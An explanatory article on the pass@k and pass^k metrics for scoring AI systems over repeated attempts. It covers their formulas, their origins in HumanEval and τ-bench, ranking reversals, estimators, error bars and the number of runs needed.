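# Pass@k and pass^k: scoring one success against success on every attempt

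## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Pass@k and pass^k (said "pass hat k") are two ways of scoring an AI system that may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. For both, an evaluator runs the system k times on each task. Pass@k credits the system if at least one run succeeds, while pass^k credits it only if every run does. Researchers mostly use pass@k in programming and mathematics, where a test can pick out one good answer from many bad ones. Pass^k comes from the evaluation of customer-service agents, where each run represents a different customer and a success with one doesn't help the others.

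The gap between the scores can be very large. A system that succeeds at a task on 80% of attempts scores almost 100% on pass@8 and 17% on pass^8.

### Why the same model gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can affect everything after it. If a program starts with the wrong data structure, for example, the rest may go wrong too. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

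The best temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that one of its smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one try at a programming problem and at 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the tries more varied, which makes them worse on average but raises the chance that at least one of the hundred is right. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

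Agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, also get different results between attempts for other reasons. In many tests, a second language model plays the user and words the same complaint differently each time. The environment can also change, such as when a shop sells out of an item, a server times out, or a search engine returns new results. Each action affects the next, so a small difference early in a long task can lead to a different outcome.

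### Tasks, attempts and verifiers

A task is a fixed problem with a fixed starting point, such as writing a function from a description, or handling a customer's request to return a lamp, given a database that holds the order. An attempt, also called a trial, rollout or sample, is one run of the system on a task, and it ends in success or failure. Attempts are independent, so nothing carries over from one to another. If a coding agent reads an error message, fixes its program and runs it again, that is all part of one attempt.

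The verifier is the procedure that determines whether an attempt succeeds. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. For a service agent, it may check the final state of a database. The success rate p is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds, and it differs from task to task.

Since success means whatever the verifier accepts, p depends on the verifier as well as on the system. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured this effect by expanding the tests for a popular set of programming problems eightyfold and correcting some faulty reference solutions. Almost every model's score fell, by as much as 19.3% with one attempt and 28.9% with a hundred, so the original tests had been accepting wrong programs.

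Developers also use verifiers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks, a verifier judges the attempts, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the successful ones more probable. Developers can reward each success separately, or they can reward a group of attempts for containing at least one success, which trains the model for pass@k, or for containing no failures, which trains it for pass^k.

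### The two scores for one task

Take a task on which the system has success rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds. For a single task, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.8 the two formulas give:

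| k | pass@k: at least one success | pass^k: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 41% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 17% |

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal, because "at least one" and "all" mean the same thing for a single attempt. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any task the system can solve at all, while pass^k approaches zero for any task it can fail. A task's scores stay the same for every k only if p is exactly 0 or 1.

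To score 90% on pass@8, a system needs a success rate of about 25% per attempt at the task, but to score 90% on pass^8 it needs about 98.7%. Improving the success rate beyond 25% can add at most 10 percentage points to pass@8, while pass^8 is still close to zero at that rate and has almost all of its range left to rise.

A benchmark's published score is the average of its single-task scores. Pass@1 and pass^1 are therefore both equal to the average of p over the tasks. For larger k, the evaluator calculates pass@k or pass^k for each task and then averages the results. Putting the average success rate into the formulas instead generally gives a different answer.

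### Pass@k and code generation

Pass@k comes from research on generating code automatically. Much of the earlier work graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) ran the code instead. Their system translated pseudocode into C++ one line at a time and kept up to 100 candidate translations of each line. It then tried combinations of the candidates, from most to least probable, until one compiled and passed a set of public test cases. The resulting program counted as a success only if it also passed tests hidden from the system.

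Kulal and colleagues called their score "success rate at B", the share of test programs that the system got right within B trials. Each trial was one call to the compiler and a run on the public tests. With 100 trials, their best method succeeded on 44.7% of the programs, compared with about 25% for the top-ranked translation alone.

Chen and colleagues credit *SPoC* with pass@k. The two measures are clearly similar, but the trials in *SPoC* are not independent attempts in the sense of the formula above. Each trial is the next program on a ranked list, so the search never tries the same program twice and the chance of success changes as it goes down the list.

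The standard form of pass@k comes from a paper by Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained GPT models on public Python code and called the result Codex. To test it, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They sampled solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of the k samples passed all its tests. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

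Three of the problems help explain that jump. Codex had a success rate of 0.9 on one, 0.17 on another and 0.005 on the hardest. Over a hundred independent attempts, the formula gives a practically 100% chance of at least one success on the first two and a 39% chance on the hardest. At k = 100, a problem that Codex failed five times in six therefore counts as much as one it solved nine times in ten.

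This is reasonable if somebody can find the working program among the hundred. In code generation, unit tests can identify it, and Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of choosing the best sample using an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. They also tried choosing among the hundred samples using the model's own probabilities, because a programmer using autocomplete has no tests for a half-written function. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 44.5% of the problems this way, compared with 37.7% from one sample and 77.5% when the sample was chosen using unit tests. Most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on having a verifier available at the time of use.

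### Pass^k and τ-bench

A customer-service agent cannot hold the same conversation eight times and keep the best one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds such agents, proposed pass^k for this kind of work in their benchmark *τ-bench* (June 2024).

In τ-bench, the agent being tested plays a service representative for an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The second model has instructions, hidden from the agent, that describe who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept if they can't have it. The agent has to find this out through conversation. It must follow a written policy, and it has tools, functions that look up or change records in a database of customers and their orders or bookings.

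The tools enforce only part of the policy, and the agent has to apply the rest. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench*, a reference article on the benchmark, describes an airline booking tool that accepts a number of bags even though the correct charge depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class. An agent that relies on the tool to catch mistakes will get such a booking wrong. Other rules require some ingenuity. For example, a customer with a basic-economy ticket may be unable to change the flight but still be allowed to cancel it and book another.

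The original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. When a conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. Where the task requires it, the program also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as the size of a refund. The agent can phrase its messages however it likes and look up any number of records, as long as the database ends up in the right state. Each task was meant to have only one permissible outcome, although later audits found some faulty tasks. An agent can also pass even if it changes an order before the customer has agreed to it.

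This design isolates the effect of changes in the simulated customer's wording fairly well. The customer's goal stayed the same on every attempt, and the tools behave identically whenever they get the same input and the same database. The agents ran at a temperature of zero and the simulated customer at a temperature of one, according to systems-analysis.ru.

Sierra's *𝜏-Bench*, the post that announced the benchmark, explains that its makers wanted a new score because existing benchmarks focused on average performance. A company that deploys an agent to the public needs it to behave consistently over millions of conversations. But an agent that always handles returns and never handles exchanges can have the same average score as one that handles each of them half the time.

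The strongest agent in the original study ran on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. On a single attempt, it completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was only about 25%, which Sierra described as a 25% chance that the agent would resolve eight cases of the same issue with eight different customers. If the agent had succeeded 61.2% of the time on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and done much worse on others.

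### What became of τ-bench

Those results are now dated. Sierra announced a new version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, on June 11, 2025. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the main addition, a telecom company whose simulated customers have tools of their own. A customer can, for instance, switch airplane mode on and off on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk them through the repair. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks on a single attempt. In one place, the paper wrongly defines pass^k as the fraction of k runs that succeed, which would only be an estimate of p. The correct definition is the one from 2024, which requires all k runs to succeed.

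The next release, τ³-bench, came out on March 18, 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, it added spoken conversations and a simulated bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents, and it corrected tasks in the older domains. Banking is by far the hardest text domain. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that by the spring of 2026 the best models routinely completed more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on one attempt. GPT-5.5, which led in banking when that post appeared in May, completed 37.4% of the banking tasks and had a pass^4 of 20.6%.

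Sierra's later paper *Hyper-𝜏-bench* introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a customer-service agent itself, using a simulated company's records. The benchmark then tests that agent on τ-bench-style tasks that the model never saw while building it. The best configuration that Sierra tried without human help, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of these tasks.

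## How can two systems with the same average success rate rank in opposite orders?

Two systems can have the same average success rate, or pass@1, but have their successes spread differently across tasks. One may complete some tasks on every attempt and the rest on none, while the other completes each task on only some attempts. For any k above 1, the first system then has the higher pass^k and the second has the higher pass@k.

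### Three systems on ten tasks

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. System A always completes six of them and never completes the other four. System B has a success rate of 0.6 on every task, and system C has a success rate of 0.7 on every task. The systems are invented, and their scores for k = 4 are arithmetic from the two single-task formulas, averaged over the tasks:

| System | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
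|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 1 on six tasks, 0 on four | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: p = 0.6 on all ten | 0.60 | 0.974 | 0.130 |
| C: p = 0.7 on all ten | 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.240 |

A and B tie on pass@1, but B is 37 points ahead on pass@4 and A is 47 points ahead on pass^4. More attempts don't change A's scores, because A either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. B succeeds at least once in four attempts on nearly every task but rarely succeeds on all four.

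C has a higher average success rate than A but less than half of A's pass^4. A system with the same success rate on every task would need a rate of 88% to match A's pass^4, but only 20.5% to match A's pass@4.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of models. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's pass@k rises with k, while the second's stays at 50%. Their pass^4 scores work out to about 6% and 50%.

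### Why the spread of success rates matters

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) write pass^k as the average of p^k over the distribution of success rates p in a benchmark, and pass@k as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. The rankings can reverse because these two curves have different shapes.

Suppose system A has a success rate of 0.6 on each of two tasks, while system B has 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second, so both average 0.6. B's p^4 is 0.28 higher than A's on the first task and only 0.10 lower on the second, so B has the higher average pass^4, 0.218 to 0.130. B's pass@4 is only 0.02 higher on the first task and 0.10 lower on the second, so A has the higher average pass@4, 0.974 to 0.934.

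The curve p^k is convex, meaning it gets steeper as p increases, so a gain at a high success rate adds more than an equal loss at a lower rate takes away. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave, meaning it gets flatter as p increases. When k = 1, both curves are the same straight line, and the spread of success rates has no effect.

In general, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over a set of numbers is at least the function's value at their average, and the average of a concave function is at most that value. Among all systems with an average success rate of 0.6, B therefore has the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k. A is at the other extreme, because success rates can't be further apart than 0 and 1.

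The difference between the two scores also shrinks as success rates vary more between tasks. For one task, pass@k minus pass^k is the probability that k attempts include both a success and a failure, as Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompts Live on an Arc* for groups of attempts in training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to prove that this probability can only fall when the success rate varies around a fixed average. The paper varies the rate by giving a model different hints for the same problem, but the proof also applies to variation between tasks. At k = 4, the difference is 0 for A and 0.845 for B.

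### When a reversal is possible

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, which helps to show when two systems can rank in opposite orders. It is the share of tasks on which a system's success rate is at least τ, so Cover@0.8 is the share that the system completes at least four times in five. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1).

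When k is 1, all thresholds have the same weight. As k grows, the weight in pass@k shifts towards low thresholds. Repeating the derivation for p^k gives a weight of kτ^(k−1), which shifts towards high thresholds instead (this formula is not from the paper). At k = 4, 94% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.5 for pass@4 and above 0.5 for pass^4.

A system with the higher Cover@τ at every threshold therefore also has the higher pass@k and pass^k for every k. C's Cover@τ is never lower than B's, so B can't score higher than C on either metric. But C covers all ten tasks at thresholds up to 0.7 and none above that, while A covers six tasks at every threshold above zero. Their curves cross at 0.7, and two systems can reverse order only if their curves cross.

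### Two attempts are a special case

For k = 2, pass@2 on a single task is 2p − p², and pass^2 is p². The squares cancel when the two are added, which leaves 2p. Averaged over the tasks, this gives:

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1

For every system, pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice pass@1. A scores 0.60 on both, and B scores 0.84 on pass@2 and 0.36 on pass^2, so each pair adds up to 1.20. If two systems have the same pass@1, the one that scores higher on pass@2 therefore scores lower on pass^2 by the same amount.

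*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) splits the variance, or spread, in the outcome of one attempt at a randomly chosen task into two parts. The first is the average of p(1 − p), which comes from the system's inconsistency on the same task. The second is the variance of p itself, which comes from differences between tasks. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, the total depends only on the average success rate, and it is 0.24 for both A and B, whose average is 0.6. For A, all of it comes from differences between tasks, while for B it all comes from inconsistency on each task. Pass^2 is the between-task variance plus the square of the average success rate, which is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 for A and 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 for B.

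With more than two attempts, the average and the variance are no longer enough to determine the scores. Suppose that system D has a success rate of 0.9 on five tasks and 0.1 on the other five. System E always completes three tasks, has a rate of 0.4 on five, and never completes the last two. Both have a pass@1 of 0.50, and arithmetic gives their other scores:

| System | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
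|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.785 | 0.215 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.792 | 0.300 |

D has the larger variance and leads on pass^2. By k = 8, however, a task with a success rate of 0.9 contributes only 0.43 to pass^8, and E is ahead because it has three tasks with a success rate of 1. E also leads narrowly on pass@8. Two systems with equal averages must therefore rank in opposite orders on the two scores at k = 2, but at a larger k one system can lead on both.

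### Why k must be reported

D and E also show that the ranking of two systems by pass^k can depend on k. Comparing scores with different values of k is even more misleading. B's pass^3 of 22% is higher than C's pass^8 of 6%, although C is better than B on every task.

Mistakes like this are easy to make because studies use different values of k. τ-bench goes up to eight attempts, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) ran each task three times, and other studies report five.

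Writers can also confuse the two notations. Khanal and colleagues cite GPT-4o's 25% on τ-bench's retail tasks as "pass@8" when it is pass^8. A reader can catch the error because the same agent's pass@1 was 61%, and pass@1 is the lower limit for pass@k and the upper limit for pass^k.

### Pass^k and the chance of finding a failure

Pass^k is the chance that none of the k attempts fails. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − p^k, which is the pass@k formula with failures counted in place of successes, so pass^k is one minus the pass@k for failures. Milletarì and Kundu describe pass^k as the success–failure counterpart of pass@k for the same reason.

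This makes results about rare successes useful for thinking about rare failures. For example, an agent that fails on average once in 200 attempts has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, so its pass^100 is 61%. Codex had the same 39% chance of solving, at least once in 100 attempts, the HumanEval problem on which its success rate was 0.005.

### What happens when k is large

Dragoi and colleagues show that as k increases, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with a success rate above zero. By the same reasoning applied to failures, pass^k approaches the share of tasks with a success rate of exactly 1. Both limits are 60% for A, while for B, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero.

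How quickly this happens depends on how p compares with 1/k. For large k, a task with a success rate of 1/k scores about 63% on pass@k, and a task with a failure rate of 1/k scores about 37% on pass^k. Under pass@100, a model gets almost full credit for a task it solves one time in ten and about 10% credit for a task it solves one time in a thousand.

Researchers often use pass@k at large k to estimate how many problems a model can solve. Dragoi and colleagues object that it can measure guessing instead. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. Its pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts per problem. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would have a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts. The objection is strong for mathematics problems with short numerical answers but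 much weaker for code, where a random program has almost no chance of passing the unit tests.

Pass^k has the opposite weakness. An occasional server timeout keeps p below 1, so the task's score approaches zero as k grows, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

Some statistical models of success rates include tasks that can never be solved. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) combines a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a separate group of tasks whose success rate is exactly zero. Under this model, as k grows, pass@k levels off at the share of tasks outside that group, while pass^k would fall toward zero because there is no corresponding group at exactly 1. The curve fitted to Meta's language model Llama-3-70B had most of its tasks at low success rates and a second peak at high ones, so it falls somewhere between A and B. It is hard to tell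 from a limited number of attempts whether a task's success rate is zero or just very small.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

A common shortcut for estimating pass^k is to raise a system's overall success rate to the power k. The web article *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives pass^k as (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. This is a reasonable approximation for a single task. But if c and n are totals for a whole benchmark, Jensen's inequality makes the result too low whenever success rates differ between tasks. For the same reason, computing pass@k from the overall success rate gives a result that is too high.

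Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent has a success rate of 0.2 on a task that comes up 75% of the time and 0.8 on a task that comes up 25% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.35. Raising that to the fourth power gives 1.5%, but its actual pass^4 is 0.75 × 0.2^4 + 0.25 × 0.8^4, or 10.4%.

The error is just as large with real agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing piece of software. The table compares their results for two of the models with what the shortcut would give, which is arithmetic from the pass@1 column:

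| Model | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass^5 by shortcut | pass@5 | pass@5 by shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

For DeepSWE-preview, the shortcut gives about a thirtieth of the true pass^5. Devstral-2 has nearly the same average as A and B, but its results are much closer to A's. It solves many tasks almost every time and fails many others almost every time. Measurements are needed to show whether such differences are large enough to change the ranking of real systems.

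### The same task k times, or k different tasks

The shortcut of raising the average success rate to the power k is correct when k tasks are picked independently at random and the system gets one attempt at each. It then gives the chance that the system completes them all, however much the success rates vary between tasks. With four such tasks, A and B both have a 13% chance. DeepSWE-preview would solve five randomly picked tasks in a row about 0.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the same task five times in a row.

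If the tasks are fixed in advance, the chance of completing them all is the product of their success rates. Uneven rates then become a disadvantage. A can never complete all ten tasks because it always fails four of them, while B has a 0.6% chance. A company whose agent has to complete a chain of different jobs therefore can't use pass^k to estimate its chance of success, even if k equals the length of the chain.

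A long task is a chain of steps. If each of T steps fails independently with probability e, and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes the task with probability (1 − e)^T. Khanal and colleagues compared this formula with the results of ten models on tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the tasks that take a person up to five minutes. If each 30-to-120-minute task were equivalent to four of these in a row, the model should have completed 33% of the longer tasks, but it completed only 22.2%.

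They attribute the shortfall to errors that carry over from one step to the next. This explanation is doubtful because, if the average error rate per step stays at e, clustered errors leave more attempts error-free. In the extreme case, where every step fails or none does, the chance of completing the task is 1 − e regardless of its length. A simpler explanation is that the steps in longer tasks are harder.

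## How are the scores estimated from a limited number of attempts?

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k use the success rate p, which an evaluator can't observe directly. For each task, the evaluator knows only the number of attempts, n, and the number that succeeded, c. The observed rate c/n equals p on average, but for k above 1, putting c/n into the formulas gives scores that are wrong on average. Chen and colleagues, for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues, for pass^k, avoided this by counting groups of k attempts instead.

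### Counting groups of k attempts

If an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts at a task, an evaluator can estimate pass^8 as the fraction of all possible groups of eight attempts that contain no failures. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and only one of those groups contains no failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or about 2.2%.

In general, if C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates for one task are:

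pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) counts the groups that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. Each count is zero when there are fewer than k attempts of that kind. The evaluator needs at least k attempts per task, and the same n attempts give estimates for every k up to n. At k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n.

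The pass^k formula also gives the chance of drawing k successes in a row from the n recorded attempts without replacement. The first draw is a success with probability c/n, the second with probability (c − 1)/(n − 1), and so on.

Any k different attempts are independent, so they all succeed with probability p^k. The estimate is the fraction of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeds, so its average over repeated evaluations is also p^k, which makes it an unbiased estimator. The groups overlap, which affects how noisy the estimate is but not its average.

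### The plug-in estimator

The plug-in estimator uses the observed success rate in place of p. For 8 successes in 10 attempts, it estimates pass^8 as 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same successful attempt can count several times, as if each repeat were new evidence.

Neither 2.2% nor 16.8% is very informative about this particular task. The table shows each estimator's value, calculated from the formulas, for every likely result of ten attempts if the true success rate is 0.8.

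| Successes in 10 | Chance of this result | Unbiased pass^8 | Plug-in pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The true pass^8 is 16.8%. The unbiased estimator averages exactly that, although no single result produces an estimate of 16.8%. The 2.2% is useful only as one entry in an average over many tasks, not as the agent's chance of completing this task eight times in a row.

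The plug-in estimate is exactly right when the agent succeeds eight times, but on average it is 12 percentage points too high. Because p^k is convex, an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The curve for pass@k is concave, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average. With a true success rate of 0.2 and ten attempts, pass@8 is 83.2%, but the plug-in estimate averages 71.3%.

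Averaging over tasks removes most of the noise but doesn't reduce the bias. On 500 tasks like the one in the table, both estimators would usually be within about 3 points of their own averages, so the plug-in score would be close to 29% when the true score is 17%. Making more attempts per task reduces the bias, and in this example 100 attempts would bring it down to about 1.2 points.

### How noisy the estimates are

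Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for one task. Two groups of k attempts that share r attempts contain 2k − r different attempts, so all of them succeed with probability p^(2k − r), where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The variance is the average of p^(2k − r) − p^(2k) over all pairs of groups. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

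For the task in the table, this gives a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 30 percentage points. The plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of 29 points, so accepting its bias gains little precision. The observed success rate, which estimates pass@1, has a standard deviation of 13 points, so an evaluator would need more than five times as many tasks like this one to measure pass^8 as precisely as pass@1.

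A wide range of success rates could plausibly have produced 8 successes in 10 attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to pass^8 values from about 0.2% to 82%.

### A pass^20 that isn't a whole number of tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. At k = 20, each task has only one group of attempts, so the unbiased estimate of pass^20 for each task is 1 if all 20 attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's score should therefore be a whole number of tasks divided by 507.

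Some published pass^20 scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks, as they would if the unbiased estimator had been used with 20 attempts per task. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 has a reported score of 17.60%, or 89.2 tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B has 10.93%, or 55.4 tasks. These are most likely plug-in estimates. The plug-in estimator gives a task with 19 successes a pass^20 of 36% and a task with 18 successes 12%, while the unbiased estimator gives both zero. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% does correspond to a whole number, 241 tasks, but about one score in 20 would do so by coincidence.

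The published scores alone don't show how large the bias is. For an agent whose success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true pass^20 is 4.8%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts per task averages 7.3%, about 1.5 times the true value.

### Zero successes and zero failures

If an agent succeeds in all 20 attempts at a task, both estimators give a pass^20 of 100%. But an agent with an 86% success rate would also succeed 20 times in a row about one time in 20, and its true pass^20 is 5%. Similarly, an agent with a 14% success rate has about a one in 20 chance of failing all 20 attempts, which would give an estimated pass@20 of zero when the true value is 95%.

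The usual error bars do not show this problem. An estimate's standard error is the standard deviation it would have over repeated evaluations, and evaluators normally calculate it with the observed success rate, c/n, in place of the true rate, p. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this gives zero whenever every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This is a particular problem for pass^k at large k, because most of the score comes from tasks with no observed failures.

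### More attempts don't replace more tasks

Extra attempts at a task say more about that task but nothing about other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a hierarchical model, in which the tasks are a random sample from some larger population and the attempts are a random sample within each task. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the estimated pass@1 is:

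(variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × n)

More attempts at each task reduce the error from chance variation between attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third as large, which would have been roughly right for one attempt at each of 400 different tasks.

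An evaluator who only wants to know how well an agent performs on those 20 tasks can leave out the first term, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points in the simulation. To estimate how well the agent would perform on other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator has to include both terms.

One way to estimate a score's error bar is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates the score. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the error bar. Each draw has to keep all the attempts at a task together, as Li and colleagues did. They report a standard error of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5's average success rate of 66.5%. Treating its 10,140 attempts as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.5 points.

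The bootstrap also works for pass@k and pass^k. To compare two agents on the same tasks, an evaluator can take the difference between their scores on each task and resample those differences. Tasks that are hard for both agents then add little to the uncertainty. Resampling doesn't help if the benchmark's tasks are unlike those the agent will face in use.

Milletarì and Kundu had up to 40 attempts per task. They recalculated the average success rate from smaller random subsets and found diminishing returns from additional attempts, particularly on benchmarks with many tasks. They do not recommend a fixed number of runs. By their formula, when measuring pass@1 with a fixed total number of attempts, it is better to add tasks than to make more attempts per task. For larger k, each task still needs at least k attempts.

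### How much a score changes between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score on a fixed benchmark varies by chance. They tested three models in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), each at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in total.

For a given combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any model in either scaffold.

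When the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A developer who runs an agent once before a change and once after it could easily see a gain of 2 or 3 points even if the change had no effect.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using a power analysis to choose the number of runs, where each run covers the whole benchmark. A power analysis calculates how much data is needed to detect a difference of a given size. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs and two agents' true scores differ by Δ, each agent needs at least 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

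| True difference in pass@1 | Runs if σ = 0.7 points | Runs if σ = 1.5 points | Runs if σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. In one study, ten runs per combination were enough to detect a difference of 2 points but not 1.

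These numbers apply only to pass@1 on the same 500 tasks. A developer with 36 runs of each agent can establish that one is a point better on SWE-bench Verified, but the result may not carry over to other programming tasks. Generalizing to those tasks adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which extra runs don't reduce.

Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k with k above 1 alongside pass@1. Their largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, which they mislabel in their introduction as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview alone.

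### The Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, which describes how likely each success rate is before any attempts, and updates it with the results. The paper's default prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the average of the updated distribution is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

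For 20 successes in 20 attempts, this method gives an estimated success rate of 95.5% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, instead of 100% with no apparent uncertainty. It also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability if the prior is right.

Hariri and colleagues prove that with this prior and the same number of attempts at every task, the Bayesian calculation ranks models in the same order as their observed success rates. Its advantage is that it shows which differences between models are too small to trust.

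A test of the Bayesian method used problems from four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts at each problem, and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of 11 models to settle into its final order. On the HMMT problems, the Bayesian ranking took an average of 44 attempts and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On the BrUMO problems, the averages were 27 and 49.

This is weak evidence against pass@k, because the final order was the ranking by average success rate after all 80 attempts. Pass@k can correctly rank models in a different order, and this test counts that as a failure to settle. The results do show that pass@k is an inefficient way to find the model with the highest average success rate.

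Measuring even the average success rate can take many attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts per question, the method ranked them correctly 84% of the time. It took 199 attempts per question, or almost 6,000 per model, to reach 95% confidence in the order.

Hariri and colleagues recommend adding attempts until the credible intervals are as narrow as the evaluator decided in advance, rather than using a fixed number of runs. If two models' intervals still overlap, the evaluator should not declare a winner. This rule is cautious, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test of the difference would find it significant. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty about a model's performance on the test's questions, so they are too narrow for claims about other questions.

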